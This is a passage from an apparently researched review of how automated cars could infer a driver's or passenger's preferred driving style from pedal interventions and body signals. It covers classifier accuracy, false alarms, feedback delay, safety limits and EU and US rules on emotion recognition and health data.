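Many participants complained that the car didn't show the reason for its speed. The display could show a limit and a set speed of 70 km/h while the car drove faster or slower based on what it had learned earlier. Several people said this was the main reason they gave the ordinary system a higher overall rating, even though they preferred the adaptive system's speeds. They suggested an icon or a short message on the instrument panel.

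### Which presses to learn from

The simulated road had no situations the system couldn't handle, so the car treated every intervention as a preference, including accidental ones. Participants found it difficult and irritating to undo what the car had wrongly learned. The averaging may partly explain this. If an accidental press raises the plan from 60 to 70 km/h and the driver brakes to 60 on the next drive, the new plan is 65. The driver has to keep correcting the same mistake because each correction removes only half of the remaining error.

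On a real road, the car would also have to ignore pedal presses that were responses to traffic. The car's movement afterwards doesn't help much in identifying them. Mulhall, Lenné and colleagues grouped hundreds of takeovers in real Level 2 driving by the car's movement, and found similar groups for Cadillac's Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot, including braking, accelerating and evasive takeovers. But a driver might brake because they wanted a gentler approach or because they had seen a cyclist.

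Schwager trained a classifier to separate interventions that expressed a preference from other interventions, using the commuters' dictated reasons as labels. Its inputs included speed, pedal use and the distance to the next roundabout, turn or change of speed limit. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 92.1 per cent. A crude rule that treats every accelerator press as a preference and every brake press as a response to something else scored 75.1 per cent, so the choice of pedal alone is quite informative.

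Going by the figures for each type of intervention, the classifier recognised about 98 per cent of requests for more speed but only 61 per cent of requests for less. Its inputs contain almost nothing about crossing traffic, so it often can't distinguish a driver who wants to take a turn more slowly from one who is giving way. A car that relied on this classifier would learn from nearly every request to speed up but miss many requests to slow down, so it would gradually become more assertive than its driver wants.

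Results for a new driver would probably be worse. The thesis split the interventions at random between the training and test sets, so the same person's presses at the same roundabout could appear in both.

Schwager proposes that the car should learn only from interventions that a driver repeats at the same place. This would filter out most accidental interventions, since few drivers repeatedly press the wrong pedal at the same place. It would also slow down learning, and a driver who takes a road once a month would wait a long time for any change.

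### How often and how hard

Pedal presses can also measure how people feel about a driving style. In one simulator experiment, a fully automated car drove through four types of junction in a conservative, a moderate and an aggressive style. Participants pressed the accelerator or brake to show that they were dissatisfied.

Most statistical methods handle such data badly, because many of the values are zero. The researchers used a two-part mixed model, which estimates separately whether someone presses at all and how far they press when they do. The average press is the product of the two:

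$$\text{average press} = P(\text{press}) \times \text{average depth when pressing}$$

A driver who brakes at 30 per cent of junctions and pushes the pedal 40 per cent of the way down has the same average across all junctions, 12 per cent, as one who brakes at 60 per cent of junctions and pushes it 20 per cent of the way. The first driver objects less often but more strongly. The model is "mixed" in the same way as Sajedinia and colleagues' models.

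People pressed the accelerator more often and harder with the conservative style, and the brake more often and harder with the aggressive style. A larger difference between the car's style and the person's own affected how often they braked but had little effect on how hard. Designers should therefore be cautious about treating a harder press as a sign of a stronger preference. The Porsche algorithm gives harder presses more weight to some extent, because it averages speed and a harder press produces a higher speed.

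The researchers present these presses as an indicator of trust. But participants pressed to show dissatisfaction, so the accelerator presses, at least, seem closer to a measure of preferred style.

### Carrying a takeover over to the next event

The Porsche algorithm can learn only about roads that the driver has already used. The network in the Honda patent *Adaptive trust calibration* (US 12,286,138, granted in April 2025) can use a takeover at one event to help choose the driving style for the next, even on an unfamiliar road. For example, if the driver presses the brake at a crossing, the car could approach a later left turn differently.

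The patent distinguishes only two types of event, those involving pedestrians and those involving vehicles, so a left turn and following a lorry count as the same type. The Porsche commuters often wanted a change at one bend but not at another, which two types can't represent. The approaches could be combined, with the network choosing a style for new roads and stored corrections adjusting it on familiar ones.

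Takeovers aren't essential to the invention. One independent claim covers a predictor that uses only the current driving style and the type of event, while another requires the current driving style and a takeover.

The absence of a takeover is also an input to the network, but its meaning may change outside the laboratory. Under the Honda experiment's instructions, not pressing a pedal was a fairly good sign that the driver was content, but ordinary drivers have no such instructions. Drivers should also press the pedals less often as the car gets better at choosing a style, which leaves less evidence when their preference changes.

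### Compared with body signals

A pedal press indicates whether the driver wants to go faster or slower, which most body signals don't. Pedal presses could also serve as labels for training a model on body signals, so that the driver wouldn't have to answer a questionnaire. But they would label only the moments when the driver chose to act.

The commuters made a preference intervention only about once every three minutes, while sensors record pupils and pulse continuously. A press also comes after the car has begun to do something the driver dislikes, and body signals arrive late too. On a commute this delay hardly matters, because the car can do better the next morning, but it does matter for a visitor who drives through an unfamiliar town only once.

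A greater weakness is that drivers often put up with a style they don't like. Four of the 17 commuters did not agree that they were satisfied with the driving in situations where they had not intervened. One driver with a long commute told Schwager they had grown tired of correcting the car and eventually accepted its behaviour. Another saw no point in correcting it because it would drive the same way next time. Some drivers also let small or brief differences pass.

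Researchers can also misread a lack of intervention. In *Do you trust me?*, most participants didn't intervene when an apparently automated car swerved to avoid a sudden hazard. The researchers took this as a sign of trust, although they hadn't measured trust with a questionnaire. Some participants may not have had time to react.

Body signals could in principle reveal unease that a driver never acts on. They are less promising for drivers who have resigned themselves to a dull, slow car, because boredom causes little arousal.

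Drivers also take over for reasons other than disliking the car's style. *Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers use partial automation?* reports a survey of people who use partial automation, in which 76 per cent said they switch it off when they don't trust it and 68 per cent said they do so when driving is fun. Taking over to enjoy a mountain road doesn't mean the driver wants the car to drive it differently next time.

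A takeover may reflect a passenger's preference rather than the driver's. Tesla drivers interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* described switching off the automation because their passengers were uncomfortable. One said his wife had threatened him with divorce papers if he used it again with her in the car. A system that learned from his takeovers would record her preference as his and apply it even when he drove alone.

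Robotaxi passengers have no pedals, so a carmaker would have to give them another control, such as Kalabic and colleagues' yes and no buttons, or rely on body signals.

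## Limits in continuous use

Nearly all of the models described so far made their predictions after the drive was over. When a car adjusts its driving based on each prediction, the change in the ride alters the signals used for the next prediction. The system also has to keep predicting for hours, through phone calls, hot weather and sensor faults that researchers can exclude in a laboratory.

### Trials in which a signal changed the driving

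In one simulator trial, a brain signal changed how the car drove. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles Integrating Passenger Physiological States by fNIRS*, had ten people watch a simulated car brake behind another vehicle, respond to a car cutting in and approach a crossing pedestrian. They wore a device that shines near-infrared light into the forehead to measure changes in blood oxygen, which follow brain activity. Participants first pressed a key whenever a situation felt risky, and the team used those key presses to train a separate classifier for each person.

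A learning algorithm then drove the car. In every other run, a "risky" reading switched control from the algorithm to the intelligent driver model, the car-following formula that Zheng and colleagues also used. The algorithm learned to imitate the formula's actions in those moments. With this help it learned faster, and the car accelerated and braked less abruptly.

The signal measured perceived risk, so it could be used to make the car more cautious but never livelier. The algorithm had also only begun learning to drive, so almost any competent substitute would have improved its driving. Zhang and colleagues compared the combined system only with the same algorithm learning alone. A comparison in which the formula took over at random, or whenever the gap ahead became short, would have shown whether the brain signal itself helped. Participants didn't rate ride comfort, and none had any driving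 experience.

The classifiers had an average balanced accuracy of 77 per cent. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of risky moments and the share of safe moments that a classifier recognises. Accuracy may be lower on a new day. Each person provided about 3,550 five-second slices of data, almost five hours in total, from a session of 1 hour 40 minutes, so the slices must have overlapped heavily. The article doesn't describe keeping neighbouring slices out of the test data. The researchers also acknowledge that the signal arrives too late when danger develops quickly.

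*Adaptive Driving Agent* (Goldman, Harounian and colleagues, 2020) tested a more complete loop without body sensors. Its simulated taxi in San Francisco predicted discomfort from the taxi's motion, nearby traffic and the current event. Every 5.5 seconds, it predicted whether the passenger was about to complain. If so, it found the nine most similar moments in earlier passengers' rides and made the correction that most of those passengers had requested.

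The team, from General Motors and Bar-Ilan University, ran three experiments with different people:

| Version of the taxi | People | Average corrections per person |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed starting styles | 30 | 20.9 |
| Passenger chose one of three starting styles | 30 | 12.2 |
| Passenger chose, then the car adapted | 34 | 7.4 |

Letting people choose a starting style reduced corrections more than the adaptation did. The adaptive car made an average of 19.7 changes per person, and Goldman and colleagues count 16.2 of them as accepted because the passenger did not object. This count is generous, since people often put up with a style they dislike. Still, passengers asked for fewer changes when the car acted on its guesses about them, as did drivers in the Porsche trial, where the guesses came from pedal presses.

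Other researchers bring the body in earlier, while the software is learning to drive. *Visceral Machines* (2018) proposes training a simulated car with a reward that mixes progress on the task, $r$, with a prediction of how a human body would respond, $\tilde{r}$:

$$\hat{r} = \lambda r + (1-\lambda)\tilde{r}$$

The weight $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. If it were 0, the car would be rewarded only for keeping people calm, and standing still might be the best way to do that. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) similarly predicts brain responses from images of the road and adds them to the reward. Neither method needs a sensor on the person in the car, but both produce one driving style for everybody.

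Some projects, such as the EU's SUaaVE, have set out to detect passengers' states in real time and adapt the car to them, but *Development of Empathic Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) covers only a test of SUaaVE's emotion model. In cars on sale, neither Hyundai and Kia's adaptive modes nor Tesla's driving profiles use pulse, sweat or pupil measurements to set the driving style.

### A controller for simulated passengers

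In October 2026, Mo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving*, described a controller that learns a passenger's priorities from their mood. The Cornell University team tested it only on simulated passengers. Four times a second, the controller plans the next ten seconds of driving by minimising a cost, which for each step of the plan is:

$$0.5\,(w_v J_v + w_M J_M + w_a J_a) + 0.5\,J_{\text{TTC}}$$

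Here $J_v$ penalizes slow driving, $J_M$ penalizes motion sickness and $J_a$ penalizes strong acceleration. $J_{\text{TTC}}$ rises when a collision could be less than five seconds away. The controller learns the three weights $w$, which add up to 1, but the weight on collision risk is fixed.

To learn the weights, the controller compares pairs of one-minute rides and assumes that the passenger preferred the ride with the better average mood. If $C_A$ and $C_B$ are the weighted costs of two rides, the model gives the probability that the passenger prefers ride A as

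$$p(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,C_A-C_B}}$$

Suppose ride A has penalties of 10 for slowness, 6 for sickness and 4 for acceleration, while ride B, which is slower and gentler, has penalties of 14, 3 and 2. With equal weights, the probability that the passenger prefers A is 42 per cent. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, it is 94 per cent. If the passenger's mood was better in ride A, the second set of weights becomes more plausible.

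A formula set the mood of each of the three simulated passengers. Alice's mood equalled the car's speed. Bob's rose with speed and fell with acceleration and sickness. Zoey's rose with speed until she began to feel sick, then fell sharply. The team tested each passenger with low, medium and high susceptibility to motion sickness, and average mood improved in seven of the nine cases.

One failure was the case in which Zoey had high susceptibility to sickness. In one of her four test rides, sickness crossed her threshold for 7.75 seconds, and her average mood fell far below its starting level. In a weighted sum, a little more sickness counts as a little worse, so the sum can't represent a limit that a person doesn't want to cross at all. Two of Alice's three cases were successes even though only one of the four test rides improved, because that ride improved enough to raise the average.

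Learning from real passengers would be harder, because the controller here receives a perfect mood score at every instant and the passenger's preference never changes during learning. Even under these conditions, each case took 256 learning rides, or up to four and a quarter hours of driving. Mo and colleagues plan to use feedback from people next, along with models that allow preferences to change.

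A separate project gives some idea of how well a car could choose a driving style if its sensors worked perfectly. In *Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2026) collected written accounts of trips from 226 adults, including their feelings, physical state, behaviour and reasons for travelling. A language model then predicted whether each passenger wanted aggressive, standard or conservative driving. It was right for 85 per cent of 240 real accounts, up from 61 per cent before training, so it still chose the wrong style about one time in seven even when the passenger's state was described in words.

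### Why most alarms would be wrong

About 7.5 per cent of the answers that Zheng and colleagues collected asked for a more assertive car. Suppose a detector catches 70 per cent of such moments and wrongly fires on 20 per cent of the rest. Its balanced accuracy is 75 per cent, close to that of the brain classifiers. Over 1,000 moments, it would do this:

| | Detector fires | Detector stays silent |
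|---|---|---|
| Person wants a more assertive car (75) | 52.5 | 22.5 |
| Person does not (925) | 185 | 740 |

The detector fires 237.5 times and is right 52.5 times (22 per cent), which leaves 185 false alarms. A false alarm would be worse when the person wanted a more cautious car, as in about 22 per cent of answers in the same experiment. If false alarms were spread evenly, about 43 of the 185 would make the car more assertive for someone who wanted the opposite.

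In a car that judged the driver every ten seconds, this would mean about 67 unwanted changes an hour and 19 wanted ones. Acting on a single alarm would make sense only if a wanted change did at least three and a half times as much good as an unwanted one did harm. That seems unlikely when the change is to higher speed and later braking.

The car can wait until several readings agree. The next table assumes one reading per event, events 75 seconds apart as in the simulator, a constant preference, and independent errors across readings.

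| Rule for changing the style | Wishes caught | False alarms | Right when it fires | Wait after first reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 70% | 20% | 22% | none |
| Two in a row | 49% | 4% | 50% | 1 min 15 s |
| Three in a row | 34% | 0.8% | 78% | 2 min 30 s |
| Four out of five | 53% | 0.7% | 86% | up to 5 min |

A five-minute delay may be acceptable when inferring a mood that lasts the whole journey, but it makes inferring a reaction to a single crossing useless, because at 12 m/s the car would be 3.6 km further on.

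Faster readings would shorten the wait, but consecutive readings tend to be wrong for the same reasons. If a driver is talking excitedly on the phone, for example, that will mislead the next reading as it did the last. Suppose one false alarm raises the chance of another from 20 to 60 per cent. Two in a row would then occur 12 per cent of the time instead of 4, and the two-reading rule would be right only 25 per cent of the time, so waiting for the second reading would gain almost nothing.

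Taking the driving situation into account can help more than waiting for more evidence. If 30 per cent of people stuck behind a slow lorry want more assertive driving, a single alarm from the same detector is right 60 per cent of the time. A car could therefore limit its inference to situations in which people often want a different driving style.

### From a ten-minute drive to a whole year

At first, the car has no data on how a new owner's body normally behaves. Zhang and colleagues recorded 20 seconds of rest before each task, then trained a new classifier for each person on 90 short drives. In the real-car experiments, accuracy fell from one person to another, which suggests that a car could not skip this stage. Most owners would not complete it, so the car would have to start with a cautious style and collect its baseline during ordinary driving.

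A moving average that gives older data less weight would keep the baseline current, but the effects of lasting unease would also become part of that baseline. If the average has a half-life of ten minutes, and a driver's heart rate stays 10 beats per minute higher because they dislike the car's style, the measured rise drops to 5 beats per minute after ten minutes and 2.5 after 20, although the driver is as unhappy as before.

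Researchers can mistake signal drift for a reaction to stressful events if those events tend to come late in a drive. *Tracking Driving Stressors through Multimodal Physiological Monitoring* (2025) controlled for this in a simulator by comparing the period after each planned stressor with a calm period matched in time. Its model's area under the curve was only 0.661. The labels recorded whether a stressor had occurred, so the model may have detected general arousal or mental effort rather than stress. Inferring preferred driving style would also require linking stress to preference.

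Habituation would cause a different error. If a person's body stops reacting to a manoeuvre they still dislike, the system will infer that they now accept it. The evidence is thin and mixed. Facial reactions weakened with repetition in van Elburg and colleagues' simulator, but reported discomfort hardly changed over two months in the Chemnitz experiment. Neither experiment followed people through months of daily driving.

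The learning method can also go wrong over time. *Situation Awareness for Driver-Centric Driving Style Adaptation* (Haselberger, Stuhr and colleagues, 2024) trained models to copy where five drivers positioned the car in its lane, which is manual style rather than preferred style. When the data arrived in instalments, a neural network improved at first and then stopped improving, because new data overwrote what it had learned. A table that stored the driver's average position for each type of scene avoided this problem, but a plain average changes slowly. After 1,000 examples of one type of scene, a new one counts for only about a thousandth of the result, so the car could take a long time to adapt if the driver's taste changes.

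#### Lost signals and distracted people

Sensors fail more often outside the laboratory. *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction* reports abandoning two signals over eight studies with 144 people, mostly in automated vehicles. Heartbeat showed no significant relation to feelings or to the car's behaviour, and the brain-signal headband had an unsteady sampling rate and inconsistent time stamps. A camera in a hand-held tablet filmed faces from too low an angle to be useful. *Evaluation of a Dry EEG System for Application of Passive Brain-Computer Interfaces* found that a cap could record brain signals well enough in a car, but described the discomfort after longer use as unacceptable.

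The more sensors a car combines, the less often it has complete data. If five sensors each work 95 per cent of the time and fail independently, all five work together only 77 per cent of the time. The car has to mark missing signals as missing, because if it records a lost pulse signal as an unchanging one, for example, it may conclude that the driver is calm.

Passengers may also not be paying attention to the driving. In a small shuttle study, the same team trained a model to detect from brain signals whether each of six passengers was looking at a tablet, with 84 per cent accuracy. The model did better on unfiltered data, and the researchers suspect that it had learned the noise from head movements. An ordinary camera can detect those movements more directly. When the camera shows that a passenger is reading, the car should stop using gaze to infer style, because the passenger's gaze then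 has little to do with the driving. Sleep is a bigger problem because a sleeping passenger's low arousal could look like boredom and prompt the car to speed up.

#### More than one person, more than one cause

When several people are in a car, the system has to identify whose signal it has measured. *Audiovisual Affect Assessment and Autonomous Automobiles* (2022) points out that it would need to separate overlapping voices before assessing each passenger. A passenger's presence may also change the driver's own signals. *Carrying a passenger and relaxation before driving* describes an experiment designed around the expectation that it would affect the driver's heart, skin and breathing. If so, a baseline from solo commuting would be wrong on a family trip. Even with perfect measurements, designers would still have to decide whose preference counts when the driver is bored and the passenger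 is frightened.

The cause of a reaction is also hard to identify. In the final street test for *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction*, six of the 32 passengers had one of their ten fastest breathing rates at the same spot, where the car changed lanes unusually close to the kerb. But in an earlier test, some clusters of breathing peaks had no visible cause. The researchers suspected that people had been talking to the safety operator, so they added a microphone to check. The first transcription software they tried added words nobody had said to more than half of the passengers' transcripts, though a newer model did not.

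### The car changes what it measures

*Audiovisual Affect Assessment and Autonomous Automobiles* suggests that if a car slows down because it has detected fear, and the passenger then becomes irritated, the car could use this reaction to learn that its guess was wrong. This is attractive because the passenger doesn't have to answer any questions. But the irritation might come from the slower speed, the braking or a cyclist who happened to appear, and the system has to identify the cause before it can learn from the reaction.

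Delay makes this harder. Imagine a scale from 1 (most cautious) to 4 (most assertive), on which a driver wants 3 and the car starts at 2. Because the body reacts late, each reading reflects the style at the previous event. The car corrects a fraction $g$ of the difference:

$$s_{k+1} = s_k + g\,(3 - s_{k-1})$$

Here $s_k$ is the style at event $k$. The results depend heavily on $g$:

| Event | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
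|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full correction ($g=1$) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Quarter correction ($g=0.25$) | 2 | 2 | 2.25 | 2.50 | 2.69 | 2.81 | 2.89 | 2.94 | 2.96 |

If the car applies the full correction each time, it keeps swinging between too cautious and too assertive, even when every reading is accurate and the driver's preference never changes. Applying only a quarter of each correction lets it settle close to the right style after several events. Real readings contain errors, so a real car would need to make even smaller corrections.

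Preferences may also change with use. A driver who has become used to a brisk car may want it brisker, or may tire of it by the end of the day. A model trained on recorded rides has no examples of people responding to the changes it makes. Improving its accuracy on those recordings therefore won't show whether the driving style and the driver's preferences stabilize when each affects the other. Only trials in which the model's predictions control the car can test that.

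### Keeping an inferred wish within limits

Drivers take some responsibility for going faster when they press the accelerator, but not when their pupils widen. The system should therefore act on an inferred preference for assertive driving only within limits on speed, following distance and braking that apply to everyone, whatever the model predicts.

The October controller shows how difficult such limits are to enforce. Its fixed weight on collision risk penalises danger but doesn't rule it out, so a separate supervisor checks each plan and replaces it if the car might hit something or leave the road. The supervisor stepped in on 1.6 per cent of control steps during learning, and the full system had no collisions. In the final tests with high susceptibility to motion sickness, it overrode 4.3 per cent of steps for Alice, who likes speed, and 0.6 per cent for Bob, whose wish for speed is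 weaker.

The backup mechanisms exceeded the car's motion limits on 106 control steps, mostly when the planner failed to find a solution and used a simple substitute. Sideways acceleration once reached 11.7 m/s², against a limit of 2.2 m/s². Mo and colleagues say that both backup mechanisms need the same limits as the planner before anyone puts the system in a real car.

In a Level 2 car, the driver is part of the safety system, and trust can make them less vigilant. A researcher quoted in UW–Madison College of Engineering's *What were they thinking?* says that these systems need constant monitoring and that people aren't providing it. In the Honda and San José experiments, higher trust was associated with fewer takeovers and a preference for more assertive driving. A driver who takes over less often may be content or may have stopped paying attention.

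Style inference could make inattention more dangerous. Zheng and colleagues found a link between gazing at the sky and wanting a more assertive car. A model that learned this link would make the car speed up for drivers who had stopped watching the road. Using illustrative reaction times, suppose an attentive driver in the most cautious style, at 11 m/s, reacts in 1.5 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s². The car stops in about 27 metres. In the most assertive style, at 14 m/s, a driver who takes 3 seconds to react and brakes at the same rate needs about 58 metres. When a driver looks away, a Level 2 car should prompt them to watch the road and should not become more assertive.

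Using trust as a target carries a similar risk. *Toward Trust-calibrated Customized Vehicle Automation* (Liu, 2022) proposes training a customised car with people's trust as part of the feedback. The stated aim is to calibrate trust, so that people rely on the car as far as its abilities justify. A system rewarded simply for higher trust would still be rewarded for raising trust beyond that point.

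### Designs that ask less of the signals

A car can reduce these problems by adjusting its style only slightly after each inference. Small steps limit the effect of a wrong guess and, as the example with the delayed readings shows, help the style to settle. The car could also require less evidence to become more cautious than to become more assertive, since wrongly becoming assertive is more dangerous. It would then also need an upper limit on caution, because a long run of false alarms could otherwise make it drive far too slowly.

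The system should show drivers when it changes its driving style, as drivers in the Porsche trial asked. A short message such as "longer gap" also lets the driver object while the reason is still fresh in mind.

People must be able to object easily to how the car drives. In early trials, Goldman and colleagues found that people understood the car's ten driving settings but couldn't tell which one to change, or by how much. They did better with eight everyday requests, such as "More Speed", "Less Gap" and "More Comfort", which they could use at any time to reverse what the car had done. Such a correction is also a far better label for future learning than a lack of objection.

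The car can use its inference to decide when to ask the driver, who then makes the decision. With the imaginary detector above, a car that asked after every alarm would ask at nearly one event in four. If it waited for three alarms in a row, it would ask about once in 30 events, or once every 38 minutes at the simulator's pace. If the errors were independent, roughly 78 per cent of those questions would reach someone who did want a livelier car. The car would still miss two thirds of such wishes, but the driver could always ask for a change.

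Carmakers can also restrict where adaptation happens. Using the scene types in the lane-position study by Haselberger and colleagues, they could switch off personalisation in chosen situations, such as near schools. Sometimes it is better to change how the car communicates than how it drives. AdVitam, the system behind *A dataset on the physiological state and behavior of drivers*, uses the driver's state to adapt dashboard lights, a vibrating seat and the way the car hands back control.

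### Permission to sense

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines emotion recognition as inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, including physical, physiological and behavioural characteristics. Its preamble counts satisfaction and excitement as emotions, but not physical states such as fatigue. A system that infers satisfaction with a driving style from pulse and gaze seems close to meeting this definition. It is unsettled whether a wish for a longer following gap counts as an emotion or an intention.

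Whether inferring driving style counts as emotion recognition under the EU AI Act matters most for people who drive for a living. The Act has banned emotion recognition in the workplace since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. Detecting a lorry driver's fatigue falls outside the ban, but a feature that adjusts the ride to the same driver's mood would be harder to defend as a safety measure. In private cars, the Act treats emotion recognition as high-risk and requires whoever deploys it to inform the people exposed to it. The Act also leaves much of the regulation of vehicle safety systems to vehicle-approval law, and it isn't clear which of the two would govern style inference.

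The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives biometric data special protection only when it is used to identify someone, so gaze and grip data would often not qualify when a car uses them only to infer driving style. Health data has special protection whatever the purpose, and months of heart recordings could easily reveal something about a person's health. A carmaker would then usually need explicit consent, and the owner's consent would not cover a passenger.

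Many cars already have the most obvious sensor, a driver-monitoring camera. In 2023, *How Do Drivers Perceive Risks During Automated Driving Scenarios?* expected driver monitoring to become mandatory soon in Europe and the US. The EU's 2019 vehicle safety regulation requires all new cars to warn of drowsiness from July 2024 and of distraction from July 2026. But it bars these systems from recording continuously or sharing their data with third parties, and requires them to delete the data immediately after processing. A style model needs weeks of data to build a personal baseline, so a carmaker could not build one by storing what the safety camera collects. It is unclear whether the carmaker could run a second system on the same camera with the driver's consent.

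American rules vary by state. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects a scan of someone's iris or face geometry, though whether tracking gaze direction involves either is debatable. Washington State's 2023 health-data law covers measurements of bodily functions and requires consent unless the company needs the data to provide something the customer has requested. A driver arguably makes such a request by switching on an adaptive mode, but that request does not cover a passenger in the back seat.

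People seem lukewarm about cars that respond to their emotions. After simulator rides, the 31 participants in an experiment by Bhalla and colleagues rated their acceptance of a car that processes their emotions at 3.24 out of 5, and of one that adapts to them at 3.15. The researchers describe this as mild agreement, but with so few people the margins of error are about 0.5 and 0.4 points, so neither rating differs clearly from the midpoint of 3. Opinions on emotion processing varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.42. All participants had also volunteered for a study in which a camera analysed their faces, so they may be more accepting of such systems than other people.
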